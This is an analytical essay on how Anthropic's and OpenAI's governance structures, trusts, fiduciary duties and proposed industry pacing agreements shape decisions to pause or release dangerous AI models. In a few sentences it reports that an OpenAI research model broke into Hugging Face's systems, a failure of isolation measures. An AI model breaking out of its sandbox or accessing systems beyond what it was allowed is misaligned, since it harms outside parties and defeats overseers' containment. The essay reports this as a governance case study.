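Anthropic published the trust agreement in October as an exhibit to its registration statement, along with its proposed charter. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that the agreement makes it hard for an outside shareholder to enforce its terms in court. To sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting shares, excluding the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held that stake for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit.

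The required tenth of the voting shares would cost at least $23 billion, since the founders' Class A shares and the ones sold in the listing were together worth about $233 billion at the offer price. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. Nobody on Sharma's list represents the public, whom the trust exists to benefit. The founders could sue the trustees for neglecting their purpose, but if the founders neglected it too, probably nobody would sue.

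Before the filing, loops had also asked Anthropic to publish a voting agreement to which the trust seemed to be a party. The agreement might have required the trust to choose directors in a certain way. Companies usually end such agreements when they list, so it may no longer matter, but it would help explain how the trust chose directors until then. The agreement that set out investors' rights before the listing was also private. The trust has no duty to make public filings, so outsiders have no regular way to learn what advice the trustees give or whether Anthropic follows it.

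### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and never put it in its charter. The policy set out the safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. If those safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause training until they were. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had not yet secured the model against theft, it would have had to stop training more powerful models until it had done so, whatever its competitors were doing.

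Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, argued that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training while competitors carried on. Parallax points out that the old rule also gave developers a reason to misreport how close they were to the limit.

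Critics replied that a firm limit is most useful when competition is fierce. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is sound but incomplete. If one of several equally capable developers stops, the others will probably build the same models a little later, and perhaps with less care. But the promise could do good even if it never slowed Anthropic's competitors. Through it, Anthropic told staff, investors and customers that a pause might come, and a director who wanted one could cite a public rule. Since February, a director who wants a pause also has to show that Anthropic is ahead.

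Under the new condition, Anthropic would stop if it was ahead, whereas under its Charter, OpenAI would stop if a careful rival was ahead. Neither promise clearly applies when several developers are level, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

The trust could not have prevented the change by itself. Under the earlier policy, the board approved amendments after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object but not veto them. The directors elected by the trust did not yet have a majority, which they gained seven weeks later. The trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it, but they did not decide whether to release it.

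The policy now gives the trust more formal power in one situation. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the dangers of its models and its plans for them. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether these assessments and plans are adequate. But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other developers' models already create the same risks.

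This is the closest the trust comes to stop power. It covers the argument that a developer under pressure is most likely to use, and the trustees can refuse without a fourth vote on the board. But it applies only if a report relies on that argument. If managers conclude that a model is safe enough on its own merits, they do not need the trust's approval, even if the trustees disagree.

The power is also set out in a company policy, which Anthropic changed substantially in February and could change again. OpenAI, by contrast, must notify California before it changes its safety committee's authority.

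Elsewhere, Anthropic's documents are less clear about who makes the final decision. Popular AI notes that the registration statement gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, helps oversee the models. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board can give managers an order, but only if it knows there is a decision to make.

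### What investors were told about the cost of safety

Anthropic told investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's, and that AI might bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that it assesses models before release and may delay them, restrict access to them or keep them from general use. An investor who read this could not reasonably claim to be surprised by a costly delay.

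Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the registration statement plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced AI development on its own and wants any limit to cover the whole industry. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor could fairly conclude that Anthropic might postpone a release by some weeks but is unlikely to stop training for long while others continue.

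Investors did not seem to mind the terms. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). When the sale closed, Anthropic and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares in all (Anthropic, 2026). The high price may mean that buyers trust the founders, or that they do not expect the mission to cost them much.

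A long pause would be expensive, because Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power far into the future. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he includes other contracts. Anthropic would probably have to keep paying most of these bills during a pause.

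Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. At Anthropic it probably would not. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion in hand before the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts the proceeds of the listing and a private sale of shares at about $117 billion after costs, which brings the total to about $248 billion. The table shows how long this would cover the computing bills if Anthropic had no revenue and the $800 billion fell due evenly.

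| Period of the commitments | Yearly bill | How long $248 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | $80 billion | About three years |
| Five years | $160 billion | About a year and a half |

These rough figures ignore salaries and other costs, but they also assume no revenue, which is much too pessimistic. If Anthropic held back a new model, customers would keep paying for the old ones. If it stopped training, it could use some of the idle computers to serve those customers. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, even though, in Mowshowitz's view, its models had slipped compared with OpenAI's.

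A three-month halt would therefore not leave Anthropic short of money, as it might a company whose loans fall due before it can fix a fault. The greater harm would be losing ground to competitors, which nobody can reliably estimate in advance. Anthropic's directors could not honestly claim that a short delay threatened the company's survival, though they might still say that a long one did.

Anthropic's suppliers also have an interest in the decision. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google invested about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, so they have very few votes. But a supplier can have influence without votes, as Microsoft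 did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic has several suppliers, so each has less power over it.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the American government and lost business as a result. In 2025 it had won a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

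Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. The label threatened more than one contract because it barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic told a court that the damage could run to billions of dollars.

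Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling did not necessarily end the dispute. The government could appeal, and Anthropic had brought a separate challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington because the department had also relied on a second law.

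The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to prevent outside harm. People under surveillance or in the path of an autonomous weapon are not its customers, and signing would have been the simplest way to protect its income. Amodei could not have known that a court would take his side. A refusal can win customers and help with recruitment, but good publicity is unlikely to have been his only motive, since the government was threatening to cut the company off from a large part of the economy.

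The lost $200 million contract was worth little more than a day's revenue by the third quarter, when Anthropic was earning about $180 million a day. The wider threat was much more serious, but the company still grew quickly and listed at $1.5 trillion.

The dispute was about what one customer could do with Claude. Anthropic did not have to stop training a model or withdraw one from sale, and it kept competing with OpenAI and Google throughout. It accepted the loss of that customer's revenue, but in the same week it declined to promise to halt development. Halting could have put its place among the leading developers at risk.

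The dispute did not test the trust either. Amodei announced the decision as chief executive, and the trustees did not have to force him to make it. They would matter most if a chief executive wanted to accept a profitable contract or release a profitable model that the directors thought too dangerous. The trustees would then need the seventh director's vote, and the founders and employees could still combine to overrule them.

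## What directors owe when stopping would hurt the company

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract. Directors face a much harder decision when holding back a dangerous model would cost their company a large part of its value, or bankrupt it. Their duties then depend on whether they must follow a foundation's deed, serve a trust's beneficiaries, balance several interests or pursue only a mission.

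### Four duties

| | Foundation's deed | Trust's beneficiaries | Balance of interests | Mission alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors must consider | The purpose in the deed | What the beneficiaries need | Shareholders' money, the people affected and the stated benefit | The mission |
| They may consider | Outside harm that could hurt the purpose | Outside harm that could reduce the beneficiaries' income | How much weight each interest deserves | Money as a means to the mission |
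| They may not consider | Their own private gain | Other people's needs at the beneficiaries' expense | Their own private gain | Shareholders' financial interests or any other interest |
| A court would ask | Was the decision lawful and within the deed? | Was it loyal and prudent? | Was it informed, disinterested and at all sensible? | No court has decided |
| Who can sue | Mainly a public authority | For a charity, mainly the attorney general | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Attorneys general, perhaps shareholders |

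None of these duties allows directors to break the law, so the differences matter when a release would be legal but dangerous.

The board of a foundation with a deed like Hempel's must put the company first, so it has no reason to let the company go under in order to protect strangers. A supervisor like Denmark's would check whether the board had followed its deed, not whether it had judged a product's dangers well. People injured by the product could sue the company for damages, but they could hardly sue the foundation's board for following its deed.

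Trustees like Hershey's owe their loyalty to the children in the school. They could consider a danger to the public if it threatened the school's income, and since 2002 Pennsylvania law has also required them to consider the local community. Trustees who find a business too risky can sell their shares, as Wellcome's did, but this protects only the beneficiaries and doesn't reduce the danger to the public.

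### The balancing duty in Delaware

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the interests of shareholders and the public. A director who never thought about one of these groups would break this duty.

The test in court is very lenient. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board has read its safety staff's report on a model with a small chance of causing great harm, and has nothing personal to gain. It would probably pass the test whether it released the model or held it back. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

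Directors who strike a bad balance are also unlikely to owe damages personally. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Owning shares does not by itself create such a conflict, so a director with a fortune in stock can vote on a release.

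The public cannot enforce the balance. Section 365 gives directors no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person. Under section 367, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

| Company | Value | Stake needed to sue over the balance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted | $852 billion | About $17 billion |
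| Anthropic before its listing, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | About $30 billion |
| Anthropic after its listing | $1.5 trillion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |

The listing therefore made it far easier to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance, although a suit over its trust agreement still requires a tenth of the voting shares. A shareholder who sued would most likely argue that the directors had given the public's interests too much weight. The trust's single share, which has no claim on profits, would almost certainly not qualify it to sue over the balance, but the trust can replace the directors it elected.

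Latsonas writes that attorneys general oversee public benefit corporations as well as nonprofits. But section 367 allows only stockholders with large enough holdings to sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, with no exception for attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general would therefore have a stronger case against the nonprofit that controls OpenAI than against the company for balancing those interests badly. No nonprofit controls Anthropic in that way.

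The company must also send shareholders a report at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that. Greg Curtis, who runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit entitled to most of Patagonia's profits, told Latsonas that the form gives boards broad discretion over their decisions and how they report on them. He worries that directors can cite several competing aims and so escape real scrutiny.

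### The duty to the mission alone

OpenAI's directors have much less choice on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, considers this the most important concession the two states obtained. The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) extends the rule to every decision by members of the Safety and Security Committee.

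The agreement bases the rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a company's certificate change how its board runs the business. This may be a weakness, because the special rules for public benefit corporations override the general law where they differ, and one of them requires directors to balance competing interests. An investor who lost money in a safety halt could argue that a certificate cannot remove a duty the statute imposes.

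The argument would probably fail in practice. Even if a court accepted it, the directors would only have to show that a sensible person could have approved the halt.

An attorney general who thought that the directors had put profit first could also look for evidence in the minutes. If they recorded a director arguing for a release because shareholders needed the revenue, that would be evidence of a breach. At an ordinary public benefit corporation, making that argument would be part of a director's job, because directors there have to consider shareholders' financial interests.

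### The limits on an acceptable risk

An example with invented numbers shows how far the duties can diverge. A company worth $900 billion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model. There is a probability p that the model will cause a catastrophe, which would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of outside harm. If the directors count only the company, the expected gain from release, in billions of dollars, is:

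20 − 900p

The company expects to gain from the release as long as p is below 20/900, or 2.2%. If the directors also count outside harm, the expected gain is $(20 − 10,900p) billion, and the limit falls to 20/10,900, or 0.18%. At a risk of 1%, the company would expect to gain $11 billion, but the company and the public together would expect to lose $89 billion.

Lawsuits would not close this gap, because the victims could not recover $10 trillion from a company that was worth $900 billion before the catastrophe destroyed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

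A foundation's board might well refuse a risk below 2.2%. Its task is to keep the company going, not to maximize its value, and a 1% chance of ruin is a lot to risk for a gain of about 2%. But it would refuse for the company's sake, so it would make the same decision even if no one outside the company would be harmed. Trustees who own 28% of the company would receive 28% of the gain and bear 28% of the loss, so their limit would still be 2.2%. At a risk of 1%, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could probably defend either decision in court.

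The answer also depends on what competitors do. If rivals would release similar models and cause 90% of the outside harm anyway, this company's release adds only $1 trillion to that harm. The limit is then 20/1,900, or 1.05%, almost six times as high as before. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk in a new kind of AI model, so directors who all wanted to protect the public could easily disagree about whether to release this one.

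### Public benefit in place of profit

A board with a mission-only duty cannot use these limits, because the $20 billion is a gain to shareholders. It has to ask what the public would gain from the release. If customers pay the company an extra $20 billion for services worth $70 billion to them, they are $50 billion better off, and the board should count that $50 billion. It should also count any benefit to people who are not customers, such as patients who get a new medicine sooner.

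Directors also leave the company's $900 billion out of the calculation, except to the extent that the mission needs the company. If the public gains $50 billion, the limit is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The benefit may be smaller than it first appears, because a delay usually only postpones it. If engineers can fix a fault in three months, the public loses three months of the model's benefits and gets the rest later.

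The argument about rivals is also much weaker for such a board. If rivals' models would cause 90% of the harm anyway, they would probably supply much of the benefit too. Suppose they would supply 90% of it. The release then adds $5 billion of benefit and puts $1 trillion at risk, so the limit is again 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The limit rose for the profit-counting company only because it discounted the harm but counted its full $20 billion profit.

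### If holding back would bankrupt the company

Now suppose the company will go bankrupt unless it releases the model. Holding back would cost it $900 billion, plus the $20 billion it would have gained, so release starts with an advantage of $920 billion.

| What the directors count | Highest acceptable risk if the company would survive | Highest acceptable risk if it would go bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
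| The company alone | 2.2% | Any risk |
| The company and all the outside harm | 0.18% | 8.4% |
| The company and the outside harm that rivals would not cause | 1.05% | 48% |

A board that must preserve the company should release the model however dangerous it is, because the company would not survive a delay. Even the directors in the bottom row, who count harm to outsiders, could approve a model with almost a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if they accept that rivals would cause most of that harm anyway and that the company cannot survive waiting.

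The mission-only rule also excludes the second column of limits, because the $900 billion belongs to shareholders. Losing much of it would not harm the public. After a bankruptcy, the researchers would find other jobs, creditors would sell the computers, and customers would turn to competitors. The public would lose only what this company did better than its replacements.

That could still be a real loss, especially if a careless buyer got the dangerous model along with the computers. A board that foresaw this could try to transfer the model to a more careful developer before the money ran out, much as OpenAI's directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic.

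### Surviving in order to do good

AI developers often argue that they can make AI safer only if they stay in business. Amodei develops this argument by saying that Anthropic can lower the overall risk from AI by showing that careful practices work and pushing competitors to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

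A careful developer could plausibly do good through its influence, and it has to exist to have any. But its survival justifies a dangerous release only if that survival prevents more harm than the release causes. Suppose the developer's influence lowers the chance that anyone causes a $10 trillion catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. Its survival is then worth 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, to the public. A release that adds a 1% chance of the same catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion. Unless the model brings large benefits of its own, the public would be safer if the company closed.

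A company can also reuse the argument for its next model. If it accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe ten times to stay in business, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The good it hoped to do by surviving has to outweigh that combined risk, which a board might never notice if it judged each release separately.

The argument also justifies less than companies tend to claim. Amodei says the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A pause that dropped Anthropic from first place to third would therefore weaken its influence without ending it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If he is right, getting rivals to match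 them achieves less than Amodei thinks.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also writes that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. The promise to stop is about AI in general, so a board that thinks safe AI is possible, but that its next model is not safe enough, still needs a rule for that model.

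Directors should also ask whether stopping would threaten the company's survival. Anthropic has enough money for a halt of several months, and OpenAI survived its 2026 pauses. Falling behind is a very different reason for a release than going bankrupt, because it doesn't put the company's existence in doubt.

### Why one company's pause may achieve little

A company that stops alone bears the whole loss, while the danger may hardly change. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites an essay in which Anthropic argued that a lone pause would change who leads without giving society a way to decide what to do next. An open letter in 2023 asked every developer to stop training the largest models for six months. None did, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

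Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard term for a situation in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all stopped.

This result can follow from the earlier numbers even when companies care about outsiders. Suppose three similar developers are each about to release a model. If all three release, there is a 1% chance of $10 trillion in outside harm, or $100 billion in expected harm. If only one stops, the expected harm falls to just $90 billion, because the other two would cause most of it anyway. Each developer therefore releases, because its $20 billion gain exceeds the $10 billion of extra harm to outsiders plus the $9 billion risk to itself. If all three stopped, they would give up $60 billion and spare the public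 $100 billion in expected harm.

But the assumption about rivals is easy to abuse. Felstead points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though they cannot all be right. Rivals might also take another year to build a similar model, which would give everyone time to prepare, or they might hold back their own models after learning why the first company stopped.

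The 90% figure also depends on the kind of danger. If a model has a fault of its own, such as a habit of breaking into other companies' computers, its developer can remove most of the danger by holding the model back, even if no other company pauses. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were largely responses to faults like this. A lone pause works much less well against a danger that comes from an ability every leading model will soon have.

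### The proposals for agreed limits

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face the following month made both companies more willing to discuss slowing down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for developers to coordinate.

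That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would provide that time without developers losing their commercial advantage. In November he outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

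Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI's plan focuses on how capable AI becomes. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and that each promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

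OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure, which indicates how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan warns that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Two companies could stop at the same perplexity limit, and one could then use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable.

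American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output, regardless of the reason. Felstead argues that a formal pause could look like such a deal. The Supreme Court once refused to let an engineers' association use public safety to justify a ban on competitive bidding. Developers could face years of litigation and triple damages. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed.

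Pachocki's version may carry less legal risk, since each developer would adopt the limits individually, without an agreement. But a developer acting alone has no assurance that others will follow. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This makes Amodei's proposal for legislation the more promising route, although Congress would have to pass it.

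The proposals also come from companies that would profit from favourable rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A company six months ahead would lose its lead if every developer had to wait at a fixed level of capability, but would keep it if every developer could improve only at a fixed speed. Amodei's speed limits would therefore protect Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's fixed levels would. Speed limits can also be defended on safety grounds, because a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up could make everyone less safe. Karpf's objection is still a good reason to let someone other than the leading company set the speed.

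Even with these problems, an agreement that other developers kept would greatly change the decision a board faces. In the example with three developers, a company that stopped under the agreement would help prevent all the harm instead of a tenth of it. It would also be less likely to go bankrupt, because customers could not switch to a newer model elsewhere. But its computing bills would be just as large, so the developer with the most debt would have the strongest reason to cheat.

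Such a limit would not cover every dangerous model. A model could score far below the agreed capability level and still have a fault that helped criminals shut down hospital computers. Its developer could release it without breaking the agreement, so the company's directors would have to decide for themselves whether to stop the release.

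## What entitles these boards to decide

A board may have clear legal authority to release an AI model, but that does not explain why a nurse in Brazil should accept the decision if the model could endanger her hospital. She did not elect the directors and cannot remove them. The board's power is legitimate only if people like her could accept the justification for it, even when they think the board has decided wrongly.

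Defenders of such boards can appeal to the founder's gift, investors' consent, the directors' expertise, their results, public supervision, or someone who represents the people affected. Most of these are much stronger justifications for a board that looks after a company than for one that decides how much danger the public should face.

### What a founder can give away

A founder may sell a company, close it or leave it to a nephew, so they may also give it to a foundation with instructions to keep it going. This right justifies most of what an enterprise foundation does. A bidder or heir who wanted the shares has no right to property that the founder chose to give away.

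The justification weakens with age, because a founder cannot foresee the markets of the next century. Philea's *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026), by three scholars of enterprise foundations, describes how an overly rigid purpose can ruin the business, while an overly flexible one lets the board drift. The European model law would allow changes to a charter if circumstances have changed significantly and a public authority approves. AI missions may need such changes much sooner. OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, more than four years before it released ChatGPT.

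A founder's deed gives a board much less authority over decisions that endanger outsiders, because founders can pass on only the rights they have. The owner of a chemical works may not poison the river, so a foundation that inherits the works may not either. OpenAI's early donors could decide how it should use their $130 million, but they had no right to decide what risks people in other countries should run, so they could not give OpenAI's directors that right.

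A board needs a right to decide whether it stops or continues. People often ask why a few trustees should deny the public a useful product, but a board that releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe also decides on behalf of everyone who would suffer from it, and hardly any of them have agreed. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) pointed out that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, so OpenAI's directors cannot defend continuing by saying that this is what OpenAI is for.

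A founder's right supports stopping better than it supports continuing. A brewer may stop brewing without asking the neighbours, but may not run a boiler that could blow up their houses. Stopping can also hurt people, such as patients who would have received a new drug sooner, and a board should consider that harm. But these patients lose a benefit that nobody had promised them, whereas the victims of a dangerous release lose something they already had. The distinction is less clear once people depend on a product. If a developer suddenly switched off a model that hospitals were using, patients could lose care they were already receiving.

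### What investors can agree to

Investors who buy shares with little or no say in the company have little reason to complain when its board uses its power as the documents allow. Weiss (2026) uses the term "aligned structuring" for the way OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately divided control and profits among founders, investors and other stakeholders. People who accept such a division can bind themselves to it, and warnings like Fried and Reiter's make their consent better informed.

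But investors can consent only to their own losses. Someone who buys $1,000 of Anthropic's shares can accept that a safety halt may cost them all of it, but cannot accept a power cut on behalf of a town. Investors' consent therefore helps justify a board that gives up profit to protect the public, but not one that endangers the public to earn a profit.

### Expertise and impartiality

A surgeon usually knows the risks of an operation far better than the patient, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, expertise can help an AI company's board estimate a model's risks, but it doesn't give the board any special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear. Two equally good experts might agree that a model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release it, because one cares more about the medicines it could help discover.

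This matters less at an enterprise foundation. If the Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors misjudge the market for weight-loss drugs, most of the loss falls on the company and the people who chose to invest in it, work for it or buy from it.

Directors without a financial stake are at least less likely to misjudge a danger for financial reasons. Frazier (2026) discusses Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard legal scholar, in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Their lack of a stake is an advantage because the people who know most about a new model usually own shares in its developer. It makes the trustees better judges of the public's interest, but it does not mean the public chose them.

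### What outsiders can check

Good results can make up for a board's doubtful mandate. Few people mind who appointed a foundation's board if the company thrives and the grants pay for good research. But outsiders can judge a board by its results only if they can see those results, and how easily they can do so varies greatly with the board's purpose.

| Purpose | What outsiders can see | What remains uncertain |
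|---|---|---|
| Keep the company going | Its accounts and its workforce | Whether the board deserves the credit |
| Keep it independent | Who holds the votes | Whether a sale would have been better |
| Pay named beneficiaries | Payments, grants, the number of pupils | Whether the board could have paid more |
| Prevent a catastrophe | Test results and near misses, if the company publishes them | How likely a catastrophe was |

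A clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer is careless and a 0.1% chance if it is careful. The chance of getting through ten releases without a catastrophe is then 90% for a careless developer and 99% for a careful one. An observer who began by thinking a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten clean releases, put the chance that it is careful at only 52%. The observer would need to see about 250 clean releases to reach odds of ten to one that the developer is careful.

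A board's decision to stop a release is even harder to judge, because the model never reaches the public. If a rival releases a similar model and nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence that the board was too cautious, for the same reason that ten releases without incident are weak evidence that a board was careful.

Outsiders can learn more from near misses. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that OpenAI's isolation measures had failed, even though no catastrophe followed. Outsiders can also check how a board works, for example whether it saw the safety staff's report and how quickly engineers could stop a model. A board meant to prevent harm therefore has to earn trust mainly through its procedures, which outsiders can examine only if the company lets them.

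### Supervision and approval

Philea's three scholars argue that supervision like Denmark's, which leaves business decisions to the board, protects foundations' legitimacy without stifling enterprise. This kind of supervision is enough for Novo Nordisk partly because other authorities protect the public. Medicines regulators, not the foundation's board, decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

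AI developers in the United States still largely make that decision themselves. Their boards need a much stronger justification than a Danish foundation's board does, because they do work that a regulator does in medicine. A supervisor who checked only whether OpenAI's directors had followed their own documents would not establish whether those documents allowed too much risk.

### Who speaks for the public

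The last possibility is that someone represents the people affected. A company's owners can sue its directors, but a charity has no owners. Its beneficiaries may be small children or people not yet born, and the law seldom lets them sue. American states therefore make the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. The attorney general can investigate the charity, though not run it, and can ask a court to stop a transaction or remove its trustees, as Pennsylvania's attorney general threatened to do at the Hershey Trust.

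In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California represent all humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Kathy Jennings of Delaware said the state needs power to "hold OpenAI accountable" for the safety of people whose information it uses. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, describes the two states' agreements with OpenAI as "additional hooks" on top of the states' existing authority over it.

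This is a better answer than most companies can offer, but the two officials are an odd choice to represent humanity. They are elected by voters in Delaware and California, which together have about 40 million people, roughly one in 200 of those the officials are supposed to represent. Eldar and Ørberg cite research suggesting that an attorney general has too little incentive to police a large nonprofit whose work extends beyond the state. Pennsylvania's attorney general acted within weeks when local jobs were at stake in Hershey. When a danger is spread across the world, Delaware's voters have no more reason than anyone else to press for action, though a catastrophe could reach them too.

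People also disagree about which risks are worth taking. An attorney general can object when OpenAI's directors put profit before safety, but has no way to find out whether most people would accept a small risk of disaster in exchange for better medicine.

Nobody clearly does the same job for Anthropic. An attorney general's duty to hold charities to their purposes does not obviously extend to a noncharitable purpose trust like Anthropic's, and no public body is among the parties that can enforce the trust agreement. The state could still act if Anthropic broke some other law, for instance by deceiving customers about safety.

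Anthropic's trustees come closest to representing the public at the company, yet they choose their own successors. They have no money at stake, and hardly anyone outside the company can hold them to their purpose. Two public officials watch OpenAI's foundation, but it has a huge financial stake. Anthropic could narrow the gap in outside oversight by amending the trust agreement to let a public body enforce it.

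### Eldar and Ørberg's reforms

Eldar and Ørberg would give foundations such as Carlsberg's a fair amount of freedom to run companies for income, but want much closer supervision when a nonprofit controls a business to pursue a social aim. When the aim is to help particular people, they recommend certification. In the United States, for example, certified community lenders must serve people who lack access to credit.

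Eldar and Ørberg doubt that certification would be enough for beneficial AI, which has no such identifiable group to serve. They propose instead that the nonprofit regularly file documents explaining how its company pursues the social aim. A public authority would review these, investigate where necessary and penalise clear failures. The authority could even remove a nonprofit board that consistently refused to use its votes for the mission, though the board could challenge its removal in court.

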